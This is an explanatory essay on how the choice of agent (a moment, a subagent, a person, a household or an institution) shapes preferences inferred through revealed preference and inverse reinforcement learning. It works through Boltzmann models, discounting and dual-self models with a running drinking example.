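# Choosing the unit of agency for preference inference: subagents, individuals, households and institutions

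## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and where the unit of agency enters

Preference inference means estimating what an agent wants from what it does or says. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) places the problem in economics, cognitive science and applied machine learning, where a social network, for example, uses a person's past behaviour to choose which stories to show them. In all three fields, the analyst assumes a model of how preferences produce choices, records some choices, and looks for the preferences that would have produced them.

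Before inferring preferences from behaviour, an analyst has to decide whose choices the data record. The unit of agency is the entity to which the analyst assigns a set of preferences. It is usually a person, but it can be smaller (one of several conflicting parts of a person) or larger (a household, an institution, a population of survey respondents). Analysts tend not to notice this decision, since data mostly arrive already sorted by person or by account, but the same record can yield quite different preferences under different units.

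### Revealed preference

The oldest version of the method infers preferences from single choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest construction: option X is at least as good as option Y for an agent if the agent chooses X from some set that also contains Y. The preference is strict if the agent never chooses Y from a set that contains X.

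This produces a usable ranking only if the choices are consistent. The standard condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If the agent chooses X when Y is available, the agent must not choose Y and not X from any other set containing both. When the axiom holds, Schenone (2023) explains, the revealed ranking covers every pair of options, contains no cycles, and accounts for the choices. When it fails, the ranking lacks at least one of these properties, but the failure alone does not show which.

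Choices can violate the axiom even when everyone involved is rational. In the encyclopedia's example, a guest stays for tea rather than go home, but leaves on the next visit when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest has learned something about the friend from the new option. A violation is therefore a reason to look for something the model may have left out, such as a second chooser. Suppose two flatmates share a shopping account. One goes to the corner shop, which stocks tea and coffee, and always buys tea. The other goes to the supermarket, which stocks tea, coffee and cocoa, and always buys coffee. Each flatmate satisfies the axiom, but the account violates it, because it shows tea chosen over coffee at one shop and coffee chosen over tea at the other.

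The axiom does not rule out treating the account as the agent, and the encyclopedia's definition allows the agent to be "either an individual or a collective". Samuelson saw the difficulty with this. *Samuelson's "Dr. Jekyll and Mrs. Jekyll" Problem* (Pollak, 2009) describes many cases in which Samuelson separated the individual from the family as the consuming agent, and notes how hard it is to make a family's demand obey the axioms.

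### Markov decision processes and their inversion

Most conduct does not come as isolated picks from a menu. What a driver does now changes where the car is a second later, and with it the options. The usual framework for such sequences is the Markov decision process, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call by far the most popular model of an observed agent. It has five parts:

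- a set of states $S$, such as the positions and speeds of the cars near a motorway slip road;
- a set of actions $A$, such as braking or accelerating;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, a number for how much the agent wants to take that action in that state;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$.

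A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value from a starting state $s_0$ is the discounted reward that it can expect to collect:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Most of what follows uses $Q^*(s,a)$, the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. This gives each action a single number that accounts for the future, so a choice within a long sequence can again be treated as a choice from a menu.

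Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy when rewards are available. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts with the states, the actions, the transitions and a record of behaviour, and searches for the reward function that best explains the behaviour. Analysts often write the reward function $R$ as a weighted sum of features, so the output is a list of weights. In a well-known application that Arora and Doshi describe, researchers recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and then trained a machine on them to fly advanced manoeuvres. A reward function transfers to new surroundings better than a copied policy does. For example, a driver's trade-off between speed and safety carries over to a new road, where the driver's old habits may be useless.

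The problem of inferring preferences from behaviour has roots in econometrics and in control theory, where Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of it in 1964. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) formulated it for Markov decision processes and identified the main obstacle, that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. This set includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Later methods add a principle for choosing among the reward functions. Instead of choosing a single reward function, Ramachandran and Amir computed a probability distribution over reward functions from prior knowledge and the expert's actions.

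### The Boltzmann choice rule and the likelihood

People do not take the best option every time. A model in which they do would give probability zero to any record that contains one slip, so IRL needs a rule that tolerates errors. The common one is the Boltzmann choice rule, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists among the most widely used behavioural models:

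$$P(a \mid s; R, \beta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

The numerator turns the value of an action into a positive weight. The denominator adds up the weights of all the actions available in that state, so that the probabilities sum to one. $R$ affects these probabilities through $Q^*$. The precision parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply choice follows value. At zero the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best action approaches one. With two actions whose values differ by 1, a $\beta$ of 1 gives the better action a probability of about 73%, and a $\beta$ of 3 gives it about 95%. Only the product of $\beta$ and the value gap matters, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is a simple case of a larger problem, which is that preferences and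 rationality cannot be separated using behaviour alone.

This formula can be derived in several ways, not all of which make the same assumptions about the chooser. One derivation starts from an axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which says that the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on what other options are available. A second, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), assumes that a person perceives each option's utility with a random error. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take the exponential form. The third, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), assumes that a person settles for an expected reward slightly below the maximum and looks for the distribution that adds no further assumption about them. This is also the Boltzmann distribution, so the same formula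 can describe a person who misperceives utilities or one who accepts a slightly lower reward.

The rule has known defects. *LESS is More* (2020) recounts the duplicates problem. If tea and coffee are equally good, the rule gives each a probability of one half, but if the shop adds a second, identical brand of coffee, each item gets one third and the total for coffee rises to two thirds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the rule is useful but objects more broadly that human motivation does not reduce to preferences or utilities alone, so inference from behaviour needs richer models of limited rationality.

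From one action to a whole record is a short step. Let $D$ be a sequence of states and actions $(s_1,a_1),\ldots,(s_T,a_T)$. The probability of the actions, given a reward function, is the product

$$P(D \mid R, \beta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t; R, \beta)$$

To use this likelihood, the analyst proposes a reward function, computes $Q^*$ for every state and action, and multiplies together the probabilities of the recorded actions. The analyst then tries another reward function to see whether the product rises. A Bayesian analyst also multiplies by a prior $P(R)$, which expresses how plausible each reward function was beforehand, and reports the resulting distribution over reward functions.

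The reward function $R$ has no index in the product, so every action from 1 to $T$ gets its probability from the same reward function, whoever or whatever performed it. The formal definition in Arora and Doshi's survey also has one expert $E$, one set of trajectories and one reward function $R_E$. The analyst must therefore decide that these actions all belong to one agent before writing down the likelihood.

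Suppose both flatmates now use the supermarket account, which records 50 purchases of tea and 50 of coffee, ignoring cocoa. If the analyst treats the account as one agent, the best-fitting reward function values the two drinks equally, and the likelihood of the record is $(1/2)^{100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. If the analyst knows who made each purchase and fits a separate reward function to each person, the likelihood can be arbitrarily close to 1, and the inferred tastes are strong and opposite. The one-agent model therefore infers an indifference that neither flatmate has, and more purchases of the same kind would not correct it. If the analyst doesn't know who made each purchase, and a coin toss decides who shops each day, the two-person model gives the record a likelihood of $(1/2)^{100}$, exactly the same as the model of a single indifferent buyer.

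An analyst can build a larger model in which the number of agents is unknown. But the analyst must still choose which possible units to include, because the model can only compare those.

### IRL at scale

For much of its history, IRL was used on small problems. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports what its authors believed to be the largest published real-world study of the method. It used a road network of some 200 million states and 110 million training routes from users' trips. Compared with a baseline that combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties, the learned rewards matched the routes people drove 15.9% more often, and the routes they took on mopeds and other two-wheelers 24.1% more often.

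That study treats the drivers in each region as a single agent. The engineers split the world into regions and fitted one reward function to each, partly to make the computation feasible. When they applied one region's reward function elsewhere, it performed worse, which suggests that the regional differences are real. The model can only treat differences between drivers in the same city as noise, and the paper leaves personalisation to future work. The learned rewards also reflect things other than preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers went through anyway, and the model compensated for the error by assigning a large positive reward to the gated stretch.

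In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare an AI system's outputs, and an algorithm uses the Boltzmann rule to fit a reward function to their comparisons. That function is then used to train the system. Research on the assumptions behind preference inference continues. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) offers an axiomatic basis for policies of this type, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops the requirement that the observed agent act optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models an agent that is still finding out what it likes. It applies the rule to a running estimate of the reward that approaches the true one over time, and so still assumes that each learner has a single true reward function.

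### The candidate units and a running example

Economists considered units of agency both larger and smaller than the individual long before IRL existed. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling observed that the consumer in economics textbooks is a single person, that theorists had come to see that a board of directors might not decide like one, and that the family had only recently made an appearance. He then suggested that an ordinary person may fail to behave like a single-minded individual because he or she is not one either. As a boy, he had resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. A warm boy made that decision at bedtime, but a cold boy woke in the night, cursed him and resolved to put the blanket back. At the next bedtime, the warm boy made the decision again.

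An invented example can be used to compare the units. Somebody offers a person a drink on each of 100 evenings, and the person accepts on 32 and refuses on 68. The person says they want to stop drinking, and they share a budget with a partner. If we model this as a Markov decision process, the state on a given evening might include recent drinking, tiredness and the money left for the month. The actions are to accept or to refuse. Accepting lowers the budget and perhaps strengthens the next day's craving. If every evening is alike and nothing carries over between them, the likelihood simplifies to $p^{32}(1-p)^{68}$, where $p$ is the probability of accepting. This likelihood doesn't depend on the order of the evenings, the person's stated wish to stop or the partner.

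| Unit | What counts as its behaviour | Question about the 100 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| A moment of a person | The choice made at that time, in the condition of that time | Does the person at nine in the evening want what the same person wanted at breakfast? |
| A subagent | No action of its own, only its pull on what the whole person does | What does each part want, and how much influence does it have on a given evening? |
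| A person | Everything the person does over the period, and perhaps what they say | Are the 32 acceptances mistakes, are the 68 refusals, or does the mixture show a mild preference? |
| A household | Joint outcomes such as spending and the division of work | Does the money spent on drink reflect the drinker's wishes, the partner's, or a bargain between them? |
| An institution | Formal decisions such as votes, rules and budgets | If a club or an employer makes the offers, what does its policy of offering show about its aims? |
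| A population of respondents | The pooled choices of many people, often a few from each | If 100 people supplied one evening each, do 32 of them always drink, or does everyone drink about a third of the time? |

The units differ in how much of their behaviour an analyst can observe. An analyst can count how often a person accepts a drink, but a subagent never accepts one by itself, so inferring its reward function requires an assumption about how several subagents combine to produce one action. With an institution, the doubt is whether it has preferences at all, because on one view in the encyclopedia it has no states of mind and can only behave in ways that an observer may interpret as choice by preference.

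The person's wish to stop is hard to fit into any row of the table. The encyclopedia describes two ways to treat people's answers to questions about their preferences. An analyst can count the answer as one more piece of behaviour, so that saying "I want to stop" is an action with its own rewards, such as peace with the partner. Or the analyst can treat it as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind, and use it as direct evidence about $R$. The second treatment seems natural when the unit is a person, but when the unit is a subagent or a moment, the analyst must also ask which one was speaking, since the wish may come at breakfast and the drink at nine.

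Evans and his co-authors describe a similar case, in which someone smokes every day while regretting it and wishing to quit. They point out that a model could predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what the person values. A model could likewise predict the 100 evenings well without identifying the values behind them, and a household model could predict the monthly drinks bill exactly without showing whether the partner had agreed to it.

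## One person who errs: conflict treated as random noise or as a systematic bias

The simplest way to read the 100 evenings is as the record of one person who sometimes errs. With two options and nothing carried over between evenings, the Boltzmann rule reduces to one equation. If $\Delta$ is the utility of accepting a drink minus the utility of refusing it, and $p$ is the probability of accepting, then

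$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\Delta$$

With a precision $\beta$ of 1 and an acceptance rate of 32%, $\Delta = \ln(0.32/0.68)$, or about −0.75. On this reading, the person mildly prefers to refuse, and the 32 acceptances are noise.

Now suppose that two subagents take turns. A planner governs 70% of evenings and accepts with probability 0.05. A craving self governs the other 30% and accepts with probability 0.95. The overall acceptance rate is the same:

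$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95 = 0.32$$

An analyst who could fit the planner and the craving self separately, at the same precision, would find utility differences of about −2.94 and +2.94. Neither has the mild preference of −0.75. That figure also differs from their average weighted by time in charge, which is −1.18, because acceptance probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1.

As with the flatmates' shared account, more data would not correct the single-agent estimate. If the cravings occur at random rather than in clusters, the two models fit the record equally well, but their predictions differ when circumstances change. Suppose a surcharge lowers the value of accepting by one unit, whoever is choosing. The single-agent model predicts that acceptances fall to 15%, while the two-agent model predicts 28%, because the craving self still accepts 87% of the time.

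The strength of the inferred preference also depends on the precision, which the analyst has assumed. At a precision of 0.1, the same 32% implies a difference of −7.5, meaning the person strongly prefers to refuse but often errs. At a precision of 10, it implies a difference of −0.075, meaning the person is nearly indifferent.

### Several priorities in one person

A person may waver between two options because strong considerations pull in opposite directions, or because neither option matters much. The Boltzmann rule treats these cases alike. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) proposes a model that distinguishes them. Flanigan and Si use "internal pluralism" to mean that one person judges by several priorities, each with its own ranking and authority. They study how people want an automated rule to behave, for example when it allocates kidneys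 to patients.

In their model, each priority has a weight and favours one of the two options by some amount. The weighted amounts in favour of the first option add up to $s^+$, and those in favour of the second add up to $s^-$. Two quantities then determine the person's state of mind:

$$r = s^+ + s^-, \qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^-$$

If the total $r$ falls below a threshold $\tau_r$, the person is indifferent. If $r$ is large enough but the gap $|\kappa|$ is smaller than $\tau_\kappa r$, where $\tau_\kappa$ is a second threshold, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person has a definite answer.

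For example, if both thresholds are 0.25, a choice with 0.45 on one side and 0.50 on the other puts the person in conflict, while a choice with 0.02 against 0.07 leaves them indifferent. The gap is 0.05 in both cases. A Boltzmann model with a precision of 10 uses only the gap, so it predicts that the person picks the weaker side 38% of the time either way.

Flanigan and Si prove that this holds generally. Standard random-utility models, including the Boltzmann rule for pairs, are exactly the special case of their model that meets two conditions. The first is that both thresholds are zero, so the model treats conflict and indifference as noise. The second is that each priority's evaluation of one case does not depend on what happens in the others.

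The second condition fails for many ordinary priorities. For example, whether "no more than two drinks a week" favours refusing a drink tonight depends on the other evenings. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a rule must give each of two goods to one of two people, one of whom is the respondent's relative. The respondent cares almost entirely about equal shares and very slightly about family. When a question covers only one good, the equality priority supports both answers equally, because equality depends on who gets the other good. The slight family preference therefore decides every answer. The fitted model contains only that preference, so the resulting rule gives both goods to the relative, and more comparisons of this kind cannot correct the error.

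Flanigan and Si then used simulations to study what happens when people must answer despite being undecided. An algorithm presented simulated people with pairs of candidates for a resource and fitted weights on five features to their choices, assuming the Boltzmann rule. When undecided, some simulated people tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some picked the candidate most like themselves. The error in the recovered weights was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights lost at most 2.6% of the available utility on average, but 39% in the worst single case. These results may be acceptable to someone who only needs decent decisions, but the goal of preference inference is to recover the weights themselves.

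Letting the simulated people report that they were undecided helped considerably. With both thresholds at 0.4, an algorithm that used these reports had a weight error of 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale that runs to 2. Forced answers gave an error of 0.16, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision as the Boltzmann rule assumes. An algorithm that discarded the undecided answers had an error of 0.34. Forced answers did better only when indecision was most severe. For learning the weights, reports that distinguished conflict from indifference were hardly more useful than a plain "I can't decide", but an analyst who wants to know whether a person is conflicted would still need the distinction.

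The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, and the algorithm chose questions for their usefulness. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision too often, to avoid effort. They also found some evidence that the indecision is real. They coded 20 interviews from an earlier kidney-allocation study, and 18 showed signs of it, such as back-and-forth reasoning or discomfort with choosing.

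This model fits the drinker only if the craving counts as one of their priorities. A drinker who enjoys company over a drink and also values their health plausibly has two authoritative priorities. If they instead regard the craving as an affliction, it isn't one of their priorities, and a model of bias may be more suitable.

### Discounting and reversals of preference

A model of systematic bias keeps one person and one reward function, but assumes that the person departs from it in a predictable direction. The best-known such bias is towards rewards that are close in time. The standard Markov decision process discounts a reward $t$ steps away exponentially, by $\gamma^t$. Hyperbolic discounting instead gives it a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. A larger $k$ means greater impatience.

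Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between \$100 and \$110 a day later. Let $k$ be 1 per day. If the \$100 is available now, the \$110 is worth 110/2 = \$55, and the person takes the \$100. If the two sums are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 100/31 = \$3.23 and 110/32 = \$3.44, and the person prefers the larger one. The preference reverses when the smaller sum is nine days away and both are worth \$10. An exponential discounter never reverses, because an equal delay multiplies both values by the same factor. The economist R. H. Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting guarantees this consistency.

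A reversal does not by itself prove that someone discounts hyperbolically. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) attributes the tendency to consume more than planned to learning and memory. In its simulations, a consumer who updates their discount factors at each step consumes more than originally planned, while one with fixed factors keeps almost exactly to the plan.

Hyperbolic discounting changes how the 32 acceptances should be interpreted. Suppose a drink gives pleasure $g$ at once and causes discomfort $c$ the next morning, one step away, with $k = 1$ per step. When the offer comes, accepting is worth $g - c/2$, which is −0.75 based on the record. Without discounting, accepting is worth $g - c$, which equals $-0.75 - c/2$. If $c = 4$, the undiscounted value is −2.75, so this single-agent model values drinking nearly as negatively as the planner does, at −2.94.

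### Naive and sophisticated agents

A discount curve does not settle how a person plans, because a plan also depends on what the person expects to do later. Evans and his co-authors distinguish two types. A naive agent assumes that its future self will weigh things as it does now. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts that its future self will be tempted. In their model, the expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$, imagined from $d$ steps earlier, is

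$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

Here $U$ is the undiscounted utility, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the agent expects to take there. The naive agent predicts $a'$ with delay $d+1$, as if that step would still be in the future when it chooses. The sophisticated agent predicts $a'$ with delay 0, the delay that will apply when it chooses.

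In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate give a numerical example with $k = 1$, so a reward $t$ steps away is divided by $1 + t$. Buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising at the next step is worth −16, and enjoying the results at the step after that is worth 30. Going home is worth 0. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive agent therefore buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy it. A resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, because it sticks to the preferences it had at the start.

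An observer who saw only the first step could not tell the naive agent from the resolute one. An analyst who ignored discounting might conclude that the sophisticated agent has no interest in getting fit.

The sophisticated agent can also be read as a series of players in a game, one for each moment, who cannot bind the later players and so make the best reply to them. Skalse and Abate's definition requires each action to be the best available given what the same policy will do afterwards, which makes the policy a form of equilibrium. Economists have studied such games for decades. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts Harris and Laibson's proof that an equilibrium exists for consumers with a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) takes up the existence of equilibria for time-inconsistent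 agents in Markov decision processes. As in other games, there may be more than one equilibrium. Skalse and Abate show that two sophisticated policies can have different values in the same environment, and that a half-and-half mixture of them may not be sophisticated.

On the game reading, the unit of agency is a person at a single moment. These units are unusually alike because they share one reward function and differ only in their position in time. The analyst therefore has only one reward function to infer, however they describe the agent.

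### Inferring preferences through a bias

Evans and his co-authors built an inference method on this model. Their agents walk around a small grid of restaurants. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar preferences, avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the cafe. The method takes such paths and computes a joint probability distribution over the agent's utilities, beliefs, type, discount rate and noise.

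The method infers from Alice's walk that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not much more, or she would have resisted the doughnuts.

In a harder case, an agent visits the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once, reaching the cafe by Beth's detour. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The fuller model, which allows time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. This figure rises as the analyst's prior puts less weight on high noise.

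People judged the same paths, as a test of whether such inferences are reasonable. Of 50 people who saw the three visits, 54% inferred a preference for the cafe, close to the model's 59%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported margin of 7 points includes an even split. The two figures also measure different things, since 54% is a share of people and 59% is a degree of belief. If every person had been 59% confident in the cafe and had named the more likely option, all 50 would have chosen it.

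The other two experiments show how much the judgement depends on background information. The 120 people who had already seen the agent visit the cafe twice, and knew that it had accurate information, gave the highest ratings to explanations about temptation. Another 71 people, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, more often said that the agent had a false belief, such as not knowing about a closer shop, or simply liked where it ended up. The three leading types of explanation were the same for the model and the people. But people's judgements show only which explanations seem plausible, and Evans and his co-authors call for a better standard for evaluating such algorithms.

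The method also assumes an answer to which preferences count, because it identifies the agent's preferences with undiscounted utility. By that standard, the drinker is biased at nine in the evening. But one could argue that the drinker knows what they want at nine, and that their preferences at breakfast have no special authority over the evening ones.

### What a correct model of the bias leaves open

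Skalse and Abate prove that the reward function remains ambiguous even if the analyst knows the discount curve, the type of agent and the precision, and has unlimited data. For naive and sophisticated agents who follow a Boltzmann-type rule, behaviour determines the reward only up to changes that raise or lower the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount. These changes don't affect the agent's behaviour, but they can change what the same person would do without the bias.

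In one version of the drinker example, a drink brings a pleasure of 1.25 and then a loss of 4 the next morning. In another, the drink is unpleasant, at −2.75, but brings goodwill worth 4 the next morning. With $k = 1$, accepting is worth −0.75 at the moment of choice in both versions, so both predict 32 acceptances. Without discounting, the first drink is worth −2.75 and the second +1.25, so an unbiased version of the person should refuse the first and accept the second.

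Skalse and Abate's theorem covers nearly every environment in which episodes always end within a fixed number of steps, requiring only that some action can affect the chance of reaching some state. In these environments, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the biased agent but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting, unless the exponential rate gives the next step the same weight as the agent's own discount curve does. This seriously limits anyone who wants to help the drinker act on undiscounted preferences, because even a perfect account of the bias is not enough to determine how to help.

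Evidence from a different setting could narrow the possibilities. Suppose the drinker had to place a binding order at breakfast, one step before the evening. The drink would then be worth 1.25/2 − 4/3, or −0.71, to the first person, who would order it on 33% of mornings. It would be worth −0.04 to the second, who would order it on 49%.

### When irrationality helps and when it hurts

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that biased behaviour can be a better guide to preferences than rational behaviour, provided that the analyst models the bias correctly. They simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They started with the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. They then altered one part of the equation at a time to produce noise, optimism, an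 illusion of control, loss aversion, several kinds of short-sightedness and other biases.

Each simulated person acted in small random environments, and an algorithm with the correct model of the bias tried to identify that person's reward function among 64 candidates. With enough data, every bias except the one based on loss aversion had at least one setting where inference worked better than with a fully rational person.

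A systematic bias can make preferences easier to infer, because a rational agent may do the same thing under many reward functions. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and merged normally if they didn't. Watching the short-sighted drivers removed about half of the uncertainty over four candidate reward functions, while watching the others removed almost none. Noise can help for the same reason. A perfectly consistent drinker who preferred to refuse would refuse on all 100 evenings, whether the preference was mild or overwhelming. The 32 acceptances reveal how strong the preference is, if the analyst knows the precision.

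When Chan and colleagues modelled biased people as noisily rational (the Boltzmann model), the resulting inferences could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a small reward nearby because it cannot see a larger one further off. An analyst using the Boltzmann model would infer that the far reward can't be much larger. In many cases, the analyst could avoid this kind of error by getting the type of bias right, even with its strength wrong. Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another also gave better results than assuming random noise.

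These findings are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, because the two studies allow different rewards. Chan and colleagues gave their algorithm a short list of candidate reward functions, in which only a few states carried any reward. Such a list can leave out the alternatives that make the general problem unsolvable. Someone analyzing real drinkers needs a similar restriction, such as independent evidence about how bad the mornings are. Chan and colleagues didn't simulate a person made of two agents, so they didn't measure the damage from mistaking a coalition for a biased individual.

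Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, applied a model of short-sightedness to real people. The model has one reward function and mixes several policies that plan different distances ahead, in proportions that depend on the situation. On new episodes of a simulated road crossing, the model's most probable action matched the person's actual choice 65% of the time, against 55% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In a highway driving task, the figures were 72% and 63%. However, the inferred reward was consistent with the standard method's.

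The form of the model matters here because the planner and the craving self also produced their 32% through a mixture of policies. The drinker could instead have a single reward function in which a drink brings a reward of 2.94 at once and -5.89 the next morning. On 30% of evenings, the person considers only the immediate gain of 2.94 and accepts with probability 0.95. On the other 70%, the person also counts the morning, expects a net loss of 2.94 and accepts with probability 0.05. One person whose foresight varies from evening to evening therefore makes exactly the same choices as the planner and the craving self.

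## Two systems acting at once: planner and doer models and how to invert them

In the model of the planner and the craving self, a single subagent made each evening's decision. Most economic models of inner conflict are a different kind of coalition model, in which two parts with different rewards or discount rates jointly produce every act. The craving is present even on nights when the drinker refuses, and refusing takes effort. To invert such a model, an analyst must use one stream of actions to infer two reward functions and how hard it is for one part to overrule the other.

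### A planner and many doers

Shefrin (2025) traces the first formal economic model of this type to a 1981 paper he wrote with Richard Thaler. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978), a working version of that paper, describes a person as an organisation with one planner and a separate doer for each period. The doer in period $t$ controls that period's consumption $c_t$ and gets satisfaction $Z_t(c_t)$, which rises with $c_t$ and does not depend on any other period. The planner consumes nothing, and its utility $V(Z_1, \ldots, Z_T)$ depends on the satisfaction of all the doers.

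The doers conflict because they share a lifetime income, and a first doer that can borrow freely will spend all of it unless something restrains it. The planner can prevent this by imposing a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, or by changing what the doer enjoys. Shefrin and Thaler suggest thinking of the second method as guilt. A guiltier doer stops spending sooner but also enjoys each unit less, so the planner adds guilt only until the enjoyment lost now equals the gain to later doers. Rules avoid this loss, but they often need outside enforcement and don't handle legitimate exceptions well.

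Their main evidence was that people pay to restrict themselves. Christmas clubs, a kind of savings account, paid no interest for many years and still attracted savers. A single consistent agent gains nothing from such an account, but a planner who expects the doers to spend might benefit from one.

When Thaler won the economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) pointed out that self-control problems can stop people from carrying out their best plan even if they can work out what it is. The planner-doer model therefore differs from a model of random error. It also differs from Strotz's account, in which a person is a succession of selves with changing tastes. Shefrin and Thaler describe Strotz's person as a set of doers without a planner, and they wanted to represent conflict at a single moment as well as change over time.

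### One long-run self and a series of short-run selves

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, specified more exactly how self-control lowers utility. Their model has one patient long-run self and a new short-run self in each period. Both kinds of self value the current period's outcomes in the same way, but the short-run selves ignore the future. In each period, the long-run self first decides how much self-control to exert, which changes the short-run self's preferences but lowers utility for both. The short-run self then acts.

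Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under fairly general conditions, the solutions of this game match those of one person maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{t-1}\big(u(y_t,a_t) - C(y_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the state (such as the person's wealth), $a_t$ is the action, and $\delta$ is the long-run self's discount factor. The term $u$ is the utility without self-control, and $C$ is the smallest cost at which the long-run self can get the short-run self to take that action. They accept that the model can equally well describe a single self with two interacting subsystems, so whether this is one agent or many is partly a matter of description. Separating $u$ from $C$ still matters, because removing a temptation changes the cost without changing the person's taste for the remaining options.

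The model predicts that people will restrict their future options. A short-run self doesn't care about choices that affect only later periods, so the long-run self can make those choices with almost no self-control. Money in a bank is easier to save than money in a pocket, and the model predicts that people will spend a small enough cash windfall in full.

Experiments have found that temptation is harder to resist when a person's mind is busy with something else. This led Fudenberg and Levine to let the cost of self-control rise more than proportionally with the immediate pleasure given up. Suppose fruit, a biscuit and a cake have long-run values of 3, 1 and −1 before control costs, and immediate pleasures of 0, 1 and 2. Let the control cost be the square of the pleasure given up. If offered only fruit or a biscuit, the person takes the fruit, which is worth 3 − 1 = 2 against 1 for the biscuit.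 If cake is also offered, the fruit is worth 3 − 4 = −1, the biscuit 1 − 1 = 0 and the cake −1, so the person takes the biscuit. This switch violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, although the person's values and pleasures haven't changed.

The details of the model are not settled. In a later revision, *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) criticised the earlier version for implying that two simultaneous decisions differ from two decisions separated by an arbitrarily short delay.

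### Temptation as one preference over menus

A model of conflict need not contain two agents. In the model of Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, a person first chooses a menu and later chooses an option from it. Their axioms imply that the person values a menu $A$ as

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\big[u(x) + v(x)\big] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

The function $u$ gives the commitment ranking, which is how the person ranks options when each is the only one on its menu. The function $v$ gives the temptation ranking. Choosing $x$ has a self-control cost equal to the highest value of $v$ on the menu minus $v(x)$.

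For the drinker, let refusing have $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, and let drinking have $u = -1$ and $v = 1$. An evening with no drink on offer is worth 1. An evening with an offer is worth 0, because the person refuses but resisting the temptation subtracts 1. If drinking had $v = 3$ instead, the person would accept, and the evening would be worth −1, the same as if drinking were the only option.

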